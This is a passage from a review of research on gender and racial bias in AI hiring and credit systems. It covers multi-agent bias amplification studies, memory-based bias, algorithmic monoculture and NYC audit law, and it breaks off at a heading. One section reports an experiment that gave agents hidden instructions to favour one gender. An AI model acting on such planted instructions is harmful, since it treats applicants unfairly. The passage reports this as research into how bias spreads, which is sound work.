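Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a remedy using a large US company's records of applicants for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. One model chose the applicants it thought likeliest to be hired if interviewed. The other gave extra credit to those it was unsure about:

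score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people the company's recruiters chose to interview. Their share fell to 4.2% under the first model and rose to 24.3% under the second. Women's share rose under both, so learning only from past selections does not always hurt under-represented groups. The test was retrospective, and the models could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed, whereas a model in live use could learn from the results of all its own choices.

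Another kind of loop changes the applicants themselves. Bower and colleagues point out that a credit score affects whether someone gets a loan, and the loan then affects the credit score. Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025) simulated lending in *MAFE*, with one agent approving loans, another deciding when to pay them out and a third adjusting repayments. Borrowers' financial profiles improve if they repay in full and worsen if they default, and in either case they can apply again. Such a loop could widen a gender gap if women got worse terms and defaulted more often as a result, but it could also narrow one, because a woman who repays a fair first loan will look safer the next time she applies.

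### How models sorted invented groups

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago, 2025) tested whether language models would form stereotypes from their own experience. The study adapted a psychology experiment in which the player fills 40 jobs in an imaginary city. For each job, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and immediately learns whether the choice was a success. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, but the player doesn't know this.

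The jobs were of four types, represented for example by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The researchers measured how strongly a player sorted the groups into different types:

sorting index = 2 − the average spread of the four groups

A group's spread is −Σ(share × log₂ share), where each share is the fraction of the group's jobs in one type. The spread is 2 if the jobs are divided equally among the four types and 0 if they are all of one type. An index of 2 therefore means complete sorting.

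| Who chose | Sorting index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading language models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models sorted the groups into different jobs more than people did. Which group ended up in which jobs varied from run to run, so the patterns came mainly from early results and not from associations with the invented names. Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones, even though they tend to do better on a standard test of stereotypes. A developer who relied on that test could think a new model was fairer when it was more prone to this sorting.

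Sticking with a group that has done well does little harm when 90% of all choices succeed. But the models also learned poorly in another version, where each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate compared with 75% to 85% at the others. After 40 rounds, two models identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Telling them they had 80 rounds did not help.

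The experiment did not test gender, and its applicants differed only in their group. Real applicants also have résumés, which might weaken the effect. When the researchers adapted the task to settling refugees in cities and added each person's age and education, most models sorted less by ethnic group. Irrelevant details, such as hair colour, reduced this sorting less.

Wu and colleagues also tested real racial groups and jobs stereotypically associated with them. Two models sorted the groups into jobs about as strongly as before, but tended to put the same groups in the same jobs each time, which suggests that existing stereotypes mattered more than early results. The same might happen with gender, since language models associate many occupations with men or women.

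Asking the models to be fair reduced sorting only somewhat. Offering a bonus for variety, which shrank each time a model hired from the same group for the same type of job, worked much better. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted less than random assignment would, although Gemini remained biased. However, if groups really do differ in their success at different jobs, the bonus discourages some good choices.

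### Memory that carries gender into later tasks

Some AI assistants store notes about users and retrieve them in later conversations. If a woman asks about maternity leave, the assistant might record that she is a mother. Months later, when she asks what salary to request, that note could influence the answer even if she doesn't mention her gender. This could matter because models have suggested lower pay when the prompt stated that a job seeker was a woman.

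*The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that stored user profiles changed models' answers to questions about other people's emotions, which should not depend on who is asking. Answers tended to be better for users with privileged backgrounds. This shows that personal information can affect unrelated tasks, although the study did not cover hiring or pay.

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias builds up over time. They gave six language models three kinds of memory and simulated 100 exchanges with a user. Another model rewrote some of the user's ordinary questions to include prejudice, for example by blaming a personal setback on a particular group. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the models on decisions about people who were identical except for traits such as gender. In the gender tests, the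 models estimated the salaries of men, women and non-binary people.

Bias grew over the exchanges and spread to decisions about other groups. An instruction to be fair helped a little, but its effect faded. Adding a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it reduced the build-up by more than half. These results cover nine kinds of bias, including race, age and disability. Because the researchers deliberately supplied the prejudice, the experiment shows that memory can preserve and spread a user's bias, but not that it would create bias from neutral conversations.

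Memory could also help women, since an assistant that remembers a woman's full work history is probably less likely to rely on stereotypes about her.

### One model, many employers

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another. But if every employer uses the same model with the same criteria, each applicant will get interviews everywhere or nowhere (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022). Companies may end up sharing models because few can afford to build their own (*Algorithmic Pluralism*, 2023).

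Suppose five employers each screen out 40% of suited women and 30% of suited men:

| | Suited women rejected by all five | Suited men rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same model | 40% | 30% |
| Five models with unrelated errors | 1.0% | 0.2% |

When employers share one model instead of using five separate ones, far more people get no interview, and the gap between women and men widens from 0.8 to 10 percentage points. But the ratio shrinks, from women being about four times as likely as men to be rejected everywhere to only a third more likely. Whether sharing amplifies the bias therefore depends on whether you measure the gap or the ratio. As for how often this happens in practice, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that very few applicants in one vendor's data were assessed by the same model at different employers.

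In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that jobs matter more than interviews. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people will end up without work however many models employers use. In their example, two firms take turns hiring one person each from a pool of three candidates. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share one random ranking or each use their own.

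They also argue that a shared model does not necessarily make a whole group more likely to be excluded. If each available model ranked all the members of some group last, using only one model would guarantee that a group was excluded, while using a mixture might give someone from every group a job. But if no model is that biased, a mixture could still exclude an entire group by chance, while a shared model could not.

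This is a good reply to the claim that shared models must increase unemployment. It is less relevant to women's share of good jobs, because a moderately biased model could reduce that share across a whole industry without excluding women altogether. It also applies less well to credit, because the number of loans is not fixed as the number of jobs is. If every lender used the same model and threshold, a woman whose risk the model overestimated could be unable to borrow from anyone.

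### Fewer chances to notice or object

When different people screen résumés, choose interviewees and make offers, each can question the earlier decisions. An agent that does all of this may leave only one person to review the final list. If each of five people had an independent 10% chance of noticing a gender gap, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single reviewer.

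The real loss is probably smaller, because people who work together may share blind spots, and reviewers often adopt a system's bias instead of correcting it. Five people who each approve the previous person's decision provide little more protection than one.

An applicant may also find it harder to object to a decision. The decisive mistake could be in the agent's notes, which she never sees, and correcting her final ranking would not remove it from the agent's memory. But designers can give applicants new ways to question a decision. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) tested a recruitment system in which several agents answered applicants' questions. One participant asked whether a woman's two-year career break after childbirth would affect her chances. Participants considered the system fairer than ordinary recruitment, although this does not show that its decisions were fairer.

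### Why more automation could reduce bias

Averaging several independent judgements can cancel out errors. If five evaluators' scores have unrelated random errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Biases in opposite directions cancel too. But if all five evaluators take two points off women's scores, women's average scores will also be two points too low. Five agents that run on the same language model may therefore provide much less protection against bias than five evaluators with different training and information.

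Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of diverse judgements a stronger objection to shared models than the risk of exclusion. They suggest combining several models into one, which could perform at least as well as using them separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

Automated steps are also easier to test than human ones. An auditor can run an agent again in a paired test and compare its notes, scores and rankings to see where a difference first appears, which is impossible with interviews that people have already held. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all outcomes depend on a single model. These advantages exist only if the developer keeps records and someone examines them. Dwork and Ilvento's result also means that the auditor must test the whole process as well as its parts.

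Replacing a biased human decision-maker with less biased software can reduce the overall gap. If women pass the three stages of a process at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90 times the rate of men, their overall pass rate is 0.77 times men's. Replacing the recruiter responsible for one of the 0.90 stages with software that has a ratio of 0.98 would raise the overall ratio to 0.84.

Evidence is mixed on whether real software would do this. In Li and colleagues' data, women made up 34% of the applicants recruiters interviewed. They would have made up 41% under the model that learned only from past selections and 38% under the one that gave credit for uncertainty. Women's share also rose when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the models. The researchers estimated that the company would have hired 27% to 32% of the people the models chose, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose.

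However, women were also about a third of all applicants, so the recruiters had chosen men and women at similar rates. If women made up 34% of applicants, the first model would have selected men at about 74% of the rate for women, below the four-fifths threshold. Replacing the recruiters would have helped women and found more people the company wanted, but the data do not show that it would have removed a bias against women.

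At the Danish job portal that Kaya and Bogers studied, removing the recruiters would probably have widened the gender gap. The recruiters were about 11% more likely to contact a recommended woman than a recommended man, which partly offset the gap left by the algorithm.

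## What have experiments with AI agents shown?

Gender gaps in language models' decisions sometimes grow when the models discuss a case or pass it from one to the next, but discussion has more often left the gaps about the same or slightly smaller. The largest increases come from experiments in which researchers planted a bias or told the agents to take sides. None of the experiments tested what happens when people oversee the agents less.

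### Group decisions on income and credit

Madigan and colleagues compared 20 groups of language models with the individual models in them. Twelve groups predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether a bank's customers were a high credit risk. Madigan and colleagues say every group had three members, but their full results list three groups with four or five.

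Most groups tried two forms of discussion. In one, each agent read the others' answers and suggested improvements. In the other, each agent wrote a draft alone, then revised it after reading the other drafts. The researchers measured bias as the difference between men and women in accuracy or another measure, and calculated how much it changed:

change in bias = (group's gap − member's gap) ÷ member's gap

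Three groups that predicted income show how much the results varied. The gaps are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Members | Each member's gap alone | Gap after each form of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

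The income groups produced 21 results. In three, the group's accuracy gap was larger than any member's. In six it was smaller than every member's, and in the other 12 it was within the members' range. The median change was a 3% reduction on the income data and an 8% reduction on the credit data. These are percentages of the original gap, so a 3% reduction would shrink an 11-point gap by a third of a point.

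Discussion had a much larger effect on false negatives, which in the income test are high earners whom the system predicts to earn less. It reduced the gender gap in this measure by a median of 80%, and the gap was less than two points in 13 of the 21 results. But the gap in positive predictive value, the share of predicted high earners who were in fact high earners, typically grew by 6%. A company could therefore conclude that discussion reduced or increased bias, depending on the measure it chose.

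Some of these changes may come from asking models to explain their answers rather than from discussion. The prompt told models working alone to answer without giving their reasoning, whereas models in a group had to give a reason. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to test single models that also explained their answers.

### Where the tenfold increase comes from

Madigan and colleagues report that groups increased bias by up to a factor of ten. The increase was in positive predictive value, for the group of GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. After one form of discussion, its gap was 25.6 percentage points:

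| Compared with | Gap alone | Change after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2.3 | +1,013% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.3 | +67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.7 | −8% |
| Average of the three | 15.1 | +70% |

The group's gap after discussion was ten times Grok 4's but slightly smaller than Claude's. Grok 4's gap was close to zero, so even a small increase would be large as a percentage. The 70% increase over the members' average is a better measure of the discussion's effect. For a company deciding whether to replace one model with a group, the relevant comparison is with the model it already uses.

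Similarly, in the credit data, GPT-4o mini's accuracy gap was 0.6 points when it worked alone and 4.4 points when it worked in a group, about seven times as large but still small. The published summary of the credit results is also unreliable. It reports increases of up to 414% in the gap in positive predictive value, but the largest increase in the full results is 48%.

Sampling error is another problem, because the income test used only 488 people. If half were women and a model was right about 80% of both sexes, the margin of error on its accuracy gap would be:

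1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 244 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 244) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points

Comparing a group with its own members is more precise because both judged the same people. But even if a group and a member gave the same answer for 95% of people, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about four points. The gap for the first group in the table of accuracy gaps increased by only two to three points, which could easily be chance. Positive predictive value has an even larger margin of error because it uses only the people whom the system predicts to be high earners.

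The researchers also ignored the direction of each gap. A system that was more accurate for men would get the same bias score as one that was more accurate for women by the same amount, so the results do not show which gender the discussions helped.

These problems weaken the evidence for dramatic increases, but they do not undermine Madigan and colleagues' main recommendation to test the whole system. A group's gap was sometimes larger or smaller than any of its members' gaps, so an auditor who tested only the individual models might not be able to predict it.

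### Passing a choice down a chain

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested whether a slight preference grows as agents pass it on. They took 70 scenarios from a discrimination test by the AI company Anthropic, covering decisions such as kidney transplants, visas and job offers. They turned each scenario into a choice among three people of different ages, races and genders. The first agent gave each person a probability of being prioritised, with the three probabilities adding up to 1, and explained its reasons. The next agent read the scenario and the earlier reasons, then did the same. In the simplest test, four copies of the same model formed a chain.

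The researchers measured how unequal the probabilities were with the Gini coefficient, which economists often use to measure income inequality. If k is the number of options and p₁ to pₖ are their probabilities from lowest to highest, then:

Gini = Σ(2l − k − 1)pₗ ÷ (k − 1)

The sum runs over each position l from 1 to k. The result is 0 if every option has the same probability and 1 if one option has a probability of 1. For probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the result is (−2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.4. The paper gives 0.267 for this example because its calculation divides by 3 instead of 2. The published results contain the same error, which makes every coefficient a third too low but does not affect the percentage changes.

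With three options, the correct formula simplifies to the highest probability minus the lowest. The table shows this difference in percentage points, averaged over the 70 scenarios and corrected for the error:

| Model | First agent | Fourth agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 58 | +42% |
| GLM-4v-flash | 23 | 29 | +29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 | 18 | −20% |
| Qwen-Max | 21 | 32 | +52% |
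| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 28 | +39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 24 | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 16 | +41% |
| Step-1-flash | 10 | 13 | +22% |

Preferences became stronger in seven of the eight models, and did so at every step in six of them. The later agents had no new facts about the three people, so they had no good reason to be more certain. Li and colleagues think the later agents treated the earlier agents' reasons as confirmation. Preferences grew more when agents read all the earlier reasons than when they read only the previous agent's, which supports this explanation.

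Giving agents different jobs, such as doctor or lawyer, did not stop their preferences from growing stronger. An agent assigned to re-evaluate earlier judgements weakened some models' preferences, but the final agent, which summarised the discussion, usually strengthened them again. Mixing models did not stop the growth either. In a longer series of connected groups, the final preference was 2.04 times as strong as the first with GPT-4o mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mixture of both.

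### Stronger preferences and gender bias

A preference can grow stronger without becoming more biased. In one scenario, the candidates for a kidney transplant were a 50-year-old man, an 80-year-old woman and a 90-year-old of unspecified gender. The first agent gave the man a probability of 0.8 because he was likely to benefit for longest, and the last agent gave him 0.9. The study counts this increase as bias amplification, but a doctor might defend choosing the man on medical grounds, and that choice would not show that the model preferred men.

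The three people in each scenario differed in age, race and gender all at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of gender. Sometimes they differed in other ways too. In a scenario about a job offer, only one candidate had launched a diversity initiative, and another supposedly had 100 years of experience. The agents gave both facts as reasons for their choices.

The prompts also told the agents to take age, race and gender into account, so a model that did was following instructions and might have ignored these characteristics otherwise. Being chosen was not always a benefit. In one scenario, the agents had to decide whether a website should permanently suspend a user's account, and then which of three users to "prioritize". They chose a 100-year-old woman because they rated her case as the most ethically complex.

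DeepSeek-V3 was the only model for which Li and colleagues examined which people the chain favoured. The last agent tended to choose women, younger people and Black people. They did not compare these choices with the first agent's, so the preference for women may have grown along the chain or been there from the start. Either way, the result is not evidence of growing bias against women.

In another test, the researchers added a sentence to a visa scenario stating that innovative achievements often come from young people. Without it, the published response gave the youngest applicant a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. With it, the first agent gave the youngest 0.6, and the three later agents gave him 0.7. The sentence therefore had a larger effect than the chain. A remark about men or women in a document that a recruiting agent reads might have a similar effect, but this test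 concerned age and covered only one scenario.

At least one published exchange also contains an error. Three agents discuss whom to meet from a dating app, then the fourth explains its choice as if the question were about insurance claims for water damage. If such errors were common, they would make the average results less reliable.

### Agents given biased instructions

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a deliberately introduced gender bias spread. Language models predicted which secondary-school students would fail mathematics or Portuguese. In some runs, one or more agents had a hidden instruction to favour female or male students in borderline cases.

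The simplest system had one agent, the predictor. A two-agent system added an explainer, which described patterns in the data to the predictor. The three-agent system also included a judge and a conventional machine-learning model trained on student records. If the predictor and the conventional model agreed on whether a student would fail, the system used the conventional model's estimate; otherwise, the judge decided.

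Wu and colleagues measured the effect of an instruction by comparing predictions with and without it:

effect = fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's

Suppose a system normally predicts that 30% of female students and 30% of male students will fail. If an instruction to favour female students changes these figures to 22% and 35%, the effect is 8 + 5 = 13 percentage points. This measure separates the effect of the instruction from any existing gender gap.

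The table shows the effect of instructions to favour female students in the three-agent system, using the mathematics data:

| Model | Explainer only | Predictor only | Judge only | Sum | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8.7 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 19.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
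| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 8.3 |

Only Gemini 3 clearly supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that multi-agent systems amplify bias beyond the sum of its parts. GPT-5.4's joint effect was also larger than the sum of the separate effects, but the 3.3-point difference is within the margin of error. For the other three models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. On the Portuguese data, the joint effect of these instructions exceeded the sum for three models, by no more than six points, and chance could explain each difference.

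The number of students was small, with about 79 in the mathematics test. If half were female, changing the prediction for one of them would move the predicted failure rate for female students by about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging three runs reduces the random variation in the models' answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from testing so few students.

Gemini 3's result still shows that a safeguard provides much less protection when it has the same bias it is supposed to catch. When only the predictor favoured female students, the conventional model could overrule it in many cases or send the disagreement to an unbiased judge. When every agent was instructed to favour them, more disagreements arose and a biased judge decided them.

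The conventional model seems to have considerably reduced the effect of biased instructions when only one agent received them. When only the predictor had them, the average effect fell by 74%, from 20.5 percentage points in the two-agent system to 5.4 in the three-agent system. When all the language-model agents had them, it fell by only 30%, from 22.5 to 15.7 points. The three-agent system also added the judge, so the conventional model may not account for all of the reduction.

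The effect also depended on which gender the instruction favoured. In the one-agent system, the average effect on the mathematics data was 24.6 points for instructions to favour female students and 9.5 for instructions to favour male students. On the Portuguese data, it was 5.9 points for female students and 15.9 for male students. An auditor who tests for bias in only one direction could therefore underestimate how easily a system is influenced.

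### Stereotypes in group discussions

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, report that discussion among agents more than tripled stereotyped answers in some settings. They gave agents multiple-choice questions, such as which colleague got drunk at an office party, about texts that did not contain enough information to answer them. The right answer was "unknown", and the other answers relied on stereotypes.

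In most tests, four copies of a model discussed each question. Some agents had no group identity, while others represented a social group, such as a nationality. The researchers told them to cooperate, debate or compete. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini finished one set of questions without a stereotyped answer:

| | No group identity | Identities from the groups in the question |
|---|---|---|
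| One agent | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Four agents cooperating | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Four agents debating | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Four agents competing | 86.5% | 26.7% |

Cooperating agents without a group identity did exactly as well as a single agent. Performance dropped most when agents had to defend the interests of a group the question was about. An employer is unlikely to design a hiring system in which one agent argues for men and another for women, but the result suggests that arguments between opposing sides may bring out stereotypes instead of correcting them.

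The measure also puts groups at a disadvantage, because a run fails if even one agent finishes with a stereotyped answer. If each of four agents had an independent 93.1% chance of avoiding one, all four would do so only 75% of the time. A majority vote could still be right when one agent was wrong. The threefold increase is the ratio of stereotyped answers after discussion to those before it, so a few additional answers can make it large when there were few to begin with.

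Less capable models did worse. When agents without a group identity cooperated, the share of runs free of stereotypes fell from 66.0% to 59.6% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 47.8% to 39.4% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The question sets covered gender, race, religion and other characteristics. Nguyen and colleagues give examples of agents describing women as vulnerable and men as competent, but they do not report separate scores for gender, so the figures do not show how common such answers were.

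### How the agents are connected

Bias in a group of AI agents can depend on how widely they share their answers. Li and colleagues found that preferences often grew most when each agent could read the work of all those before it. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini avoided stereotypes in 86.9% of runs when five agents formed a chain, and in 81.8% when every agent communicated with every other.

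In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced one or more agents' answers with biased ones and recorded how the remaining answers changed. The agents predicted income, reoffending or hospital readmission, with 1,000 cases for each task and equal numbers of men and women. Agents in chains and circles changed their answers most often, while agents in groups with more connections changed them less. In a star-shaped network, which has one agent at the centre, a biased answer planted at the centre had a larger effect than one planted at the edge.

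The source of the bias may explain the disagreement. If the bias is planted in one agent, the next agent in a chain may see only the biased answer, while an agent in a connected group also sees several unbiased ones. But if all the agents already share a preference, reading more of one another's answers gives them more answers that appear to confirm it. More connections could therefore protect a system from one faulty agent but strengthen a bias that all its agents share. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly, and they also used different models and measures.

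Chataigner and colleagues measured how often answers changed separately from whether they moved towards the planted bias. If 60 of 1,000 answers move towards the bias and 50 move away, 11% have changed, but the net movement is only 1%. The overall gender gap might hardly change, even though 110 people would receive a different decision. Some models adopted the planted bias, some moved away from it, and others changed many answers without moving consistently in either direction.

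Human reviewers who saw only the group's final decisions could miss much of this, because a change in one agent's answer often disappeared when the system combined the answers. This is reassuring if only the final decision matters, but less so if another program later reads the agents' notes.

### Two agents screening résumés

None of the experiments above tested agents on ordinary job applications. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) came closer. In its experiment, an employer's agent questioned a candidate's agent about a résumé, then decided whether to pass the résumé to human reviewers. The paper compared this with a single model that read the résumé and the job posting and decided immediately. The test used 600 pairs of postings and artificial résumés.

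GPT-5.5 passed 33.3% of the applications alone and 39.3% in the two-agent system. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 34.0% alone and 35.5% in the two-agent system. Claude's small net increase came from 39 changed decisions, as the two-agent system passed 24 applications that the single model had rejected and rejected 15 that it had passed.

Gao and Jiang then adjusted the single model's threshold so that it and the two-agent system passed similar numbers of borderline applications. With GPT-5.5, the single model passed 43 of them in all three runs and the two-agent system passed 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups. An employer could therefore adopt agents, see little change in its pass rate and still interview different people.

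The two-agent system's choices were also less repeatable when they differed from the single model's. The researchers ran the two-agent system three more times. Across the two language models, 34 of the 36 applications that both methods had consistently passed got through every time, compared with 11 of the 20 that only the two-agent system had consistently passed. For an applicant near the threshold, the result can depend on chance as well as on the method.

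This experiment cannot show whether agents favour men or women, because Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis. The résumés used placeholder names, and the researchers did not control for employment gaps or other indirect signals. Even so, a bias test of a single model may not cover an agent system built from it, because if the two select different people, their impact ratios could also differ.

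### Human oversight in the experiments

None of these studies varied human oversight. They compared one model with several, short chains with longer ones, or unbiased agents with biased ones. In Wu and colleagues' system, another language model resolved disagreements. Gao and Jiang's system sent successful applications to human review, but the experiment ended before that review began.

The agents also had limited independence. They exchanged opinions about cases the researchers had given them, but did not search for candidates, contact anyone or learn from the results of their decisions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about mistakes that might arise when an agent chooses its own information, or about bias that builds up over months of use.

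These effects are hard to separate in real hiring data. In *Applied and Filtered*, for example, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a seven-stage hiring process at Barcelona's public employment agency, where automated steps and human choices both influenced who got through.

To measure the effect of oversight, researchers would need to keep the agents and cases the same and change only the human role. They could randomly assign the same applications to a system that acts alone, one in which a recruiter approves the final list, and one in which a recruiter can also inspect and correct the agent's earlier notes. A larger gender gap without the recruiters would be direct evidence that their oversight limits the bias, while a smaller gap would mean that the recruiters add bias of their own.

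## What have audits of deployed systems found?

The largest audit of a deployed hiring tool found almost no average difference between women and men, but large racial gaps in some jobs. Audits published under a New York City law show a similar pattern. However, many applicants in both datasets did not state their gender, and few employers publish audits.

### Four million applications to one vendor

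*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, which has applicants play short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1. The researchers treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, which an average of 58% of a position's applicants received. The others probably had little chance, since a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications.

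The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. The results by gender were:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applications recommended | 55.1% | 55.7% |
| Average impact ratio | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 17 (1.75%) | 1 (0.1%) |
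| The group's applications to those positions | 4,825 (0.56%) | 194 (0.02%) |

Both average ratios are below 1 because women had the lower rate in some positions and men in others. Serious gaps were rare, but if women applying to those 17 positions had passed at the rate of the most-selected gender, the models would have recommended 1,218 more of their 4,825 applications.

The gaps by race were much larger. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact on their group. When *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* combined race and gender, the share was 44% for Black women and 35% for Black men. Overall, the models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men (53% against 52%), so the higher share does not show that they treated Black women worse. Black women sent more of their applications to the positions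 where the gap was large.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says that such tools "increase racial bias". The data show racial gaps, but they include no figures for recruiters filling the same jobs, so they cannot show an increase. The small gender gap is also hard to explain. Before an employer uses a model, pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from it, which may have helped women, but the researchers had no unadjusted models for comparison. About half of the applicants did not state their gender. The results also come from game-based assessments, so they reveal little about language models that read résumés.

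### People rejected again and again

In the same data, 35,712 people applied for exactly four positions, and one vendor's models rejected about 10% of them all four times. If each model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average across the data, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. Among the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, which is also more than chance would produce, but amounts to only about 21 people.

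Few of these applicants were assessed by the same model twice. A more likely cause of the repeated rejections is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance. One bad session could affect almost a year of applications. The researchers also reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the decisions were independent.

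An applicant could avoid failing everywhere by applying more widely. When pymetrics ran 939 people's results through 495 models, everyone passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, a person had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of failing at all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Some of the people who were repeatedly rejected may have been unsuited to every job they applied for, so their rejections were not necessarily unfair. The researchers had no measure of how well any applicant would have done the job. They also did not report repeated rejection separately for women and men.

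### How pooling hides a gap

Earlier audits of pymetrics missed the racial gaps because they pooled all the positions, and pooling can hide gender gaps too. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for nursing jobs, and as many again for engineering jobs:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Engineering | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
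| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Women and men are selected at equal rates when the jobs are pooled, but each job fails the four-fifths rule when checked separately. Some language models show this kind of pattern in paired tests, favouring women in some occupations and men in others.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gender gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job accepts 20% of applicants and another accepts 60%, regardless of gender. If 800 women and 200 men apply for the first, and 200 women and 800 men apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 28% for women and 52% for men. The ratio is 0.54, even though women and men have the same selection rate within each job. The pooled figure might still be a reason to ask why more women apply for the more selective job, but it would be poor evidence that the software is biased.

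When positions are checked separately, the ratios are unreliable for those with few applicants, so the researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated the relevant characteristic. An employer with many vacancies that each attract few applicants could group similar jobs while still checking nurses separately from engineers.

### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. It covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA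 Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the audit to calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women, and to report each group's impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

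For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for everyone in the data. This can understate the gap when an employer selects only people with very high scores. In the earlier example with bell curves, men's scores averaged 75 and women's 73, with a standard deviation of 10. If equal numbers of each apply, 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median of 74, so the published ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.85. For an employer that interviews only people who score above 90, the ratio would be 0.67.

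The rules also let auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. Liz O'Sullivan of the auditing company Parity warned against this in a public comment on the proposed rules, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). Her example was an algorithm that is fair for nursing jobs but discriminates in engineering, and passes because the audit combines the two.

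### How few employers published audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if its output is the sole factor, the most important factor, or overrides other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than an interview can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, and an outsider would struggle to check that claim.

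For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports, up to November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Some employers posted a new audit at the same web address as the previous year's, which removed the old results.

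### What the published audits say about gender

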